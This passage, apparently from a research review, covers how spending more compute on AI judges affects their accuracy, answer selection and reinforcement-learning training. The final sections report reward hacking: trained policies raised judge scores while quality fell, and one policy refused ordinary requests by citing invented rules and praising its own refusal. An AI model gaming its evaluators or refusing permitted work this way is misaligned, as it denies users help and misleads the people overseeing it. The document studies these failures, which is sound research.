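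The benefit of repeated verdicts varies more from task to task. Five votes raised the accuracy of the 7B judge from *Reward Reasoning Model* by 2.5 points on competition mathematics but by 0.4 on graduate-level science, while the paper's 32B judge gained about one point on each. Meta's 8B J1 judge showed a pattern similar to the 7B judge's.

**Checking steps in a proof.** *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a large gain from longer reasoning and almost none from voting. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in leading models' solutions to recent Olympiad problems. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked sufficient justification. The score is the same F1 as on ProcessBench, applied here to correct and faulty steps.

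Raising reasoning effort from low to high increased gpt-oss-20b's score from 59.7% to 70.9% and gpt-oss-120b's from 61.5% to 74.6%. GPT-5 improved by 12% relative to its low-effort score. Taking the majority of 4 to 16 low-effort verdicts on each step did not meaningfully improve gpt-oss-20b's score.

Pandit and colleagues suggest that several hurried checks can't replace a careful one because a judge needs time to follow each step in turn. Repeated checks also fall short because weak judges accept almost everything, so the few runs that notice an error are outvoted. GPT-4.1's two published scores imply that it accepted about 98% of correct steps but caught only 14% of faulty ones. An open 36B judge, for example, accepted without comment a step that treated a claim as true in general after the solution had proved it for a single input.

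Voting helped on ProcessBench, whose problems are mostly easier. The format may also matter, because wrong votes can be split among several steps when a judge names the first faulty step, but not when it answers yes or no. For grading whole proofs, Grayzel found that extra reasoning helped one judge and made no difference to another.

**Instruction constraints.** Longer reasoning and repeated verdicts both helped in *IF-RewardBench*, but GLM-4.6 gained far more than Qwen-3-32B. Voting over repeated verdicts hardly changed the J1 judges' accuracy on checkable instructions. Difficulty again depends on how hard the error is to spot. Jev matched GPT-6 on ordinary pairs from LLMBar, the instruction-following test, but fell 18.2 points behind when the worse answer responded well to a slightly different instruction. To notice this, a judge has to compare the answer with the exact wording of the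 instruction, which it can do in a reasoning trace.

For **factual claims**, having the evidence matters more than reasoning about it. On HaluEval's short answers, where the judge receives the evidence, 15 language-model judges scored between 83.7% and 89.9%, close to the highest score the labels seem to allow. Li and colleagues also tested longer answers with no source to check against. On 200 items split evenly between the two verdicts, Jev, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 matched 53.5%, 54.0% and 56.0% of the human labels, only slightly better than chance. Yet they gave their verdicts average probabilities of 0.91 to 0.96. A judge this confident in its mistakes would probably repeat them if it voted several times.

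A judge with access to a search engine can use extra compute to find facts. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) gave judges more tool calls, longer reasoning or parallel runs when they checked answers to difficult research questions. The best option depended on the model.

**Agent trajectories.** *OSWorld-Pro* provides the evidence on reasoning length but does not measure the effect of voting. Peng and colleagues' tests on *RuVerBench* provide some evidence on voting, which produced small gains on research reports and larger ones on coding sessions.

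**Preference and style.** Longer reasoning can help a judge be less influenced by how an answer is written. On RM-Bench, Jev's accuracy fell from 85.4% to 76.6% when the worse answer was more elaborately written, while GPT-6's fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. Jayarao and colleagues found the same tendency in a more controlled comparison. Their judges kept the same verdict about 91% of the time with thinking on and 85% with it off, averaged over all the biases they tested.

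RM-Bench questions have a right answer regardless of style, but matters of taste may not. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by an older or non-reasoning model. The readers agreed barely more often than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07, where 1 means perfect agreement. If every pair had one true winner and readers made independent mistakes, a perfect judge would match a single reader about 63% of the time. The paper argues that the readers valued different things, in which case a pair may have no true winner.

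An AI judge that combined five model configurations preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave those stories 55.2% of their votes. All five configurations tended to favor the reasoning model, so more votes would have hidden the disagreement without bringing the judge closer to the readers.

Training a judge on human preferences seems to help more than pooling untrained judges. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, the majority vote of eight untrained judges matched 47.9% of human labels, while an 8B judge trained on human preferences matched 50.5%.

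Liu and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort improved judges on open-ended tasks with no checkable answer. However, their labels came from gpt-oss-120b, and they kept only training examples on which that model's verdict was consistent. Longer reasoning helped the judges reproduce a stable standard, which readers with different tastes don't provide.

### Three reasons for a flat curve

Noisy labels, missing knowledge and a judge near its ceiling can all produce the same flat line, but they call for different remedies.

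Noisy labels are likely when several strong judges agree with each other and disagree with the label. The best check is to have people relabel those items, along with some undisputed ones as a control, without seeing the old labels or the verdicts. If accuracy rises with compute under the new labels, the judge was improving all along. If people can't agree on the new labels, a more precise question or a larger group of raters will help more than extra compute.

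A developer can test whether a judge lacks knowledge by adding the source document, a reference answer or the relevant policy to the prompt. If accuracy rises sharply, the judge could do the task but lacked the information. In Jayarao and colleagues' study, for example, a written safety policy helped the 4B judge more than thinking did. The results on claims without evidence show that the judge's confidence is a poor substitute for this test.

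When a judge already gets nearly every item right, measuring what it gains from more compute requires harder items. Li and colleagues took 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval. Jev and GPT-6 scored above 99% on the 3,286 items that the other 13 judges all got right, so more compute could have added less than 1 point there. If extra reasoning raised accuracy by 10 points on the remaining third, the overall score would rise by only about 3. Plotting those harder items separately would show the full gain, provided that their labels are sound.

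The feasibility judgments in *OSWorld-Pro* don't fit any of these explanations well. People mostly agreed on the labels, and the judge had the same recordings as the human annotators. Its score was 30 points below theirs, so it had plenty of room to improve, but it used its extra reasoning to find ways a subgoal might still be possible. Clearer instructions on when to call a subgoal infeasible might correct this with less compute than a larger thinking budget.

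## What do more accurate verdicts buy when they are put to use?

More accurate verdicts help a developer pick a good answer from several candidates, though the answer a judge picks often improves on a typical one by less than half as much as the best candidate would. Their value in training is harder to predict, because a judge can agree closely with a stronger judge on a test set and still train a model to produce answers that both judges overrate.

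### Why accuracy on pairs may not carry over

A benchmark of answer pairs tests whether a judge ranks one correct answer above one wrong answer. In best-of-N selection, a correct answer has to outscore every wrong one, so the outcome depends on the wrong answer with the highest score.

Suppose a judge scores one in ten wrong answers above any correct answer and ranks everything else perfectly. When it compares one correct answer with one wrong answer, it is right 90% of the time. When it chooses from a set with two wrong answers, it picks a wrong one 19% of the time. This rises to 57% with eight wrong answers and 97% with 32. Repeated verdicts don't help, because the judge overrates the same answers every time.

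Training makes this problem worse. A judge used only to select answers can overrate only those the model happens to write. In training, the model is rewarded for each overrated answer, so it learns to write more of them. A flaw in the judge that affects one answer in 10,000 would hardly show up on a benchmark, yet it could shape most of what the trained model writes.

### Small judges fall behind

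JETTS, a benchmark that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tests judges on selection directly. For each question, a model writes one answer with greedy decoding and nine sampled answers, and the judge picks one of the ten. The score compares its choices with the greedy answers and with a perfect selector:

helpfulness = (judge's choices − greedy) / (perfect selector − greedy)

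If greedy answers are right 60% of the time, a perfect selector would reach 80%, and the judge's choices reach 63%, the judge's helpfulness is 0.15. A negative score means the developer would have done better to skip the judge.

The 8B and 70B versions of the judge Skywork-Critic are only about 4 points apart on RewardBench, but their helpfulness on JETTS is 0.039 at 8B and 0.177 at 70B. SFR-Judge has a similar gap on JETTS, with 0.035 at 8B and 0.171 at 70B. Zhou and colleagues suggest that RewardBench is easier because its paired answers come from different models, so a judge can sometimes find the better one by its style, whereas ten answers from one model look much more alike.

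The judges helped most with instruction-following and less with mathematics, and on code their choices were mostly worse than the greedy answer. On two mathematics sets, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer. When models revised their answers using the judges' written feedback, the results never clearly beat both the greedy answer and ordinary selection. Many of the critiques concerned style, and some led a model to change a correct answer. These judges are from 2024 or earlier, so newer reasoning models would probably do better.

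### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Judges in JETTS usually chose better answers when they compared them in pairs than when they scored each one separately, because the separate scores were too generous and left many answers tied at the top. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same problem when newer models judged their own work. On one programming task, a model gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions and chose one that was too slow to pass.

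Their method shows the model two of its solutions together and asks for a rating of each from 1 to 10. A clear win counts for more than a narrow one:

weight = max(|rᵢ − rⱼ| / 9, τ)

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two ratings, and τ is a small minimum weight. Ratings of 9 and 3 give a weight of 0.67, and ratings of 6 and 5 give 0.11. Each solution's score is the weighted share of comparisons it wins. The method first includes every solution in some comparisons, then uses the rest of the budget to compare pairs with similar scores.

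With 16 solutions per problem, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, rose from 66.1% when solutions were scored separately to 73.3% when they were judged in pairs. On another programming benchmark, the benefit depended on difficulty. A single attempt already solved 99.3% of the easy problems, which left little room for improvement. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 40.2% for a single attempt to 63.9% with three comparisons per solution.

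Some of these tests gave pairwise judging more model calls than separate scoring, but pairwise judging also did better when each method had 64 calls for solving and judging combined. Under that limit, Qwen3-4B averaged 45% on code with pairwise judging and about 33% with separate scoring. This agrees with SCORPIO's results from scoring solutions in groups.

### From repeated evaluations to better choices

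*V1* uses a larger budget to compare new pairs, while *LLM-as-a-Verifier* measures the effect of having a judge evaluate the same pair again. Its main test uses recordings of AI agents working on Terminal-Bench V2's command-line tasks and checks whether the judge scores a successful attempt above a failed one.

The judge's score is the average of 20 possible grades, weighted by their token probabilities. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, accuracy rose from 74.7% with one evaluation to 77.5% when 16 were averaged. A Qwen judge improved more on videos of robots, from 81.5% with one evaluation to 87.4% with eight.

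Users can't see GPT-5.5's token probabilities, so the researchers also passed its reasoning to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Gemini's probabilities to score the attempts. The table compares these scores with the average of GPT-5.5's own whole-number scores. All figures are percentages.

| Evaluations | GPT-5.5's scores: accuracy | GPT-5.5's scores: ties | Scored through Gemini: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
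| 1 | 74.9 | 10.9 | 80.1 |
| 2 | 76.3 | 9.1 | 80.5 |
| 4 | 77.6 | 7.0 | 81.0 |
| 8 | 78.4 | 5.8 | 80.9 |
| 16 | 79.1 | 5.0 | 81.2 |

One evaluation scored through Gemini did better than the average of 16 scores from GPT-5.5 alone. Much of this is probably because finer scores remove the ties, but Gemini also read both attempts and may have corrected some of GPT-5.5's mistakes.

The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among complete attempts. It evaluated each pair eight times on each of three criteria. The next table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

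| Benchmark | Attempts per task | Average attempt | Judge's choice | Perfect selector | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2 | 5 | 83.1 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 38 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 3 | 76.1 | 78.2 | 84.4 | 25 |

The gain on Terminal-Bench is about three more tasks solved out of 89. On SWE-bench Verified, the three attempts came from three different models, the best of which solves 76.8% of the tasks by itself. Using the judge improved on that by 1.4 points, or seven of the 500 tasks.

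Selection has diminishing returns too. In a test with 20 weaker attempts per Terminal-Bench task, the average attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. The method from *V1* raised the success rate by 12 points, to 64.6%, using 1,400 comparisons across the benchmark. Comparing every pair took 13,111 comparisons, more than nine times as many, and raised the rate by only about 3 more points, to 67.4%.

### When more candidates make the result worse

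A developer can also generate more answers for the judge to choose from. Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, analyse this choice with a model simple enough to solve mathematically. It makes several strong assumptions:

- Every answer is a number, and the true answer is a weighted sum of the question's features.
- The solver learns those weights from noisy examples, and its answers to a question follow a bell curve.
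- The judge has its own idea of the right number and gives an answer a lower reward the further it is from that number.
- The k candidate answers are independent, and the error is the squared distance between the chosen answer and the truth.

The chance of choosing an answer is proportional to exp(reward / T), where T controls how strictly the choice follows the judge. As T approaches 0, this becomes best-of-k selection.

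If the judge's number is exactly right, best-of-k selection returns the answer closest to the truth. With many candidates, the error is approximately

error = (π s² / k²) · exp(Δ² / s²)

where s is the spread of the solver's answers and Δ is the distance between their average and the truth. The reason for the k² is that the distance to the nearest candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/k, and the error is the square of that distance. Doubling the number of candidates therefore cuts the error to a quarter.

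If a judge is badly misaligned, extra candidates can increase the error. As an invented example, suppose the truth is 10, the solver's answers average 9 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge picks the answer closest to 12. A single answer has an expected squared error of 2. Five candidates is about the best number, with an error of about 0.5, because picking high answers corrects for the solver's low average. With 100 candidates, the chosen answer is usually well above 10 and the error is back above 2. With unlimited candidates, the error would approach 4, the squared error of the judge's own answer.

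A higher T can limit this damage by making the choice depend less on the judge. When the judge is imperfect, the best T is often between the values that trust it completely and ignore it.

Halder and Pehlevan found both patterns when Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved school arithmetic problems and a small Mistral model judged its answers. Error was lowest at an intermediate number of candidates and an intermediate T. They present this as qualitative support, since real answers don't follow a single bell curve.

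The 1/k² rate doesn't hold for real models. Using a judge they consider nearly ideal, Halder and Pehlevan fitted an exponent of 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a small DeepSeek model, compared with 2 in the theory. Doubling the number of candidates therefore cuts the error by about 12% for the Llama model and 4% for the DeepSeek model. A more general version of the theory allows for slower rates when the solver rarely produces answers close to the right one.

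### More answers or more judging?

Every verdict uses compute that could have produced another answer. When final answers are easy to compare, as in mathematics, the developer can take the most common answer and skip the judge altogether. In *When To Solve, When To Verify*, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods at equal cost. If the model writes S solutions and a judge gives V verdicts on each, the cost, measured in solutions, is

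cost = S · (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of a verdict's reasoning relative to a solution. With λ = 2, judging eight solutions 16 times each costs as much as writing 264 solutions. The formula leaves out the text that the judge has to read, so the true cost of judging is higher.

Earlier studies had compared judging with majority voting at the same number of solutions, which leaves out the compute used to produce verdicts. With 32 verdicts per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched the majority vote using a quarter as many solutions. Once Singhi and colleagues counted the verdicts, judging took eight times as much compute to match the vote. The table shows how this varied. Its last two columns give judging's improvement over the best vote and the compute needed for it, as a multiple of the vote's compute.

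| Model and judge | Test | Compute to match the vote | Improvement | Compute for the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

The tests on MATH used only 128 problems, so some of these improvements amount to just a few problems. The pattern across budgets was more consistent. Voting did better at low budgets, and judging did better at high ones, after voting had stopped improving at around 128 solutions. Judging helped most on hard problems, where a correct answer may be too rare to win a vote. On AIME 2024, judging nearly doubled the 8B model's accuracy but used 256 times the compute.

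A developer who does use a judge also has to divide the budget between solutions and verdicts. For the 8B model, the best numbers grew with the total compute C roughly as

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

Ten times the compute should therefore go toward about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. Better judges can shift this balance. The trained judge needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted one used to reach the same accuracy, and Kim and colleagues found that judging eight answers carefully could work about as well as scoring 64 quickly.

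Majority voting can't be used for most programs, software patches or essays, because two good ones rarely match word for word. A developer instead needs tests or a judge to choose between them. For these tasks, the gains on code that Singh and colleagues report are therefore more relevant than the comparison with voting.

### Training a model on a judge's scores

When a judge supplies the reward for reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. The policy is reward hacking when it raises its score without doing what the developer wanted.

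Liu and colleagues at Meta studied this with the Qwen3 judges they had fine-tuned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the gold-standard judge. They trained three small models as policies. Each policy wrote eight answers per request, and a Qwen3 judge scored each answer from 0 to 9. As training went on, the researchers had both the Qwen3 judge and the gold-standard judge score the policy's answers to 1,000 new requests.

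With non-reasoning judges, most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them. Their gold-standard scores rose at first and then fell, a clear sign of reward hacking. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14B judge didn't prevent it. With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, especially after about 700 to 1,000 training steps.

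The judges' accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict this difference. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, measured as Krippendorff's alpha times 100.

| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from the gold-standard judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Reward hacking persisted |
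| 8B, reasoning, about 43 tokens | 79.9 | Severe reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Better, but below the full-length judge |
| 8B, reasoning, about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning at high effort | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained without the gold-standard judge's traces | 86.0 | Reward hacking persisted |

The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge less often than either 14B judge did, but policies trained with the 4B judge received much higher gold-standard scores. Longer reasoning also made the 8B judge more useful in training. But a judge that reasoned without having learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning traces had the same problem as the non-reasoning judges.

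A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold-standard judge with bad answers. In all of the more than 100 outputs the researchers inspected, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule that forbade it, and added text praising its own refusal. The gold-standard judge kept rewarding these answers even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against this behavior.

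The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, this small policy scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%. A policy trained with a pairwise reasoning judge learned similar tricks and scored 90.8%, close to the 92.4% of OpenAI's much stronger o3.

A likely explanation is that the reasoning judges learned the gold-standard judge's weaknesses along with its standards, so the same outputs tended to fool both. Longer reasoning made the judges better substitutes for gpt-oss-120b, but the study had no human ratings to show whether the same was true for human judges.

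*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* reports that giving judges high-quality reference answers improved both their accuracy and the models trained using those judges. The improvement in the models could partly reflect reward hacking, because the evidence for it includes scores on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, which also rely on AI judges. References may make some ways of fooling a judge harder, but someone would need to read the models' answers to rule out reward hacking.

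Training is safer when a program can check part of the result. Singh and colleagues trained one model to write code and to judge pairs of its own solutions, using test cases to determine which solutions were correct. They still had to prevent two kinds of reward hacking. The judge could hedge by giving every solution a middling score, so they rewarded only scores close to the truth. The solver could write empty programs that were easy to judge, so they used only pairs with at least one correct solution. The resulting model's first-attempt success rate was 2.7 to 8.7 percentage points higher than that of a model trained only to write code, with the same number of samples per problem.

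*LLM-as-a-Verifier* added a judge's score for the quality of the reasoning to a reward for correct answers in mathematics. With the added score, Qwen3-8B reached the same accuracy in about 10% fewer training steps. The reduction is small, but the reward for correct answers meant that the model was still trained to solve the problems as well as to score highly with the judge.
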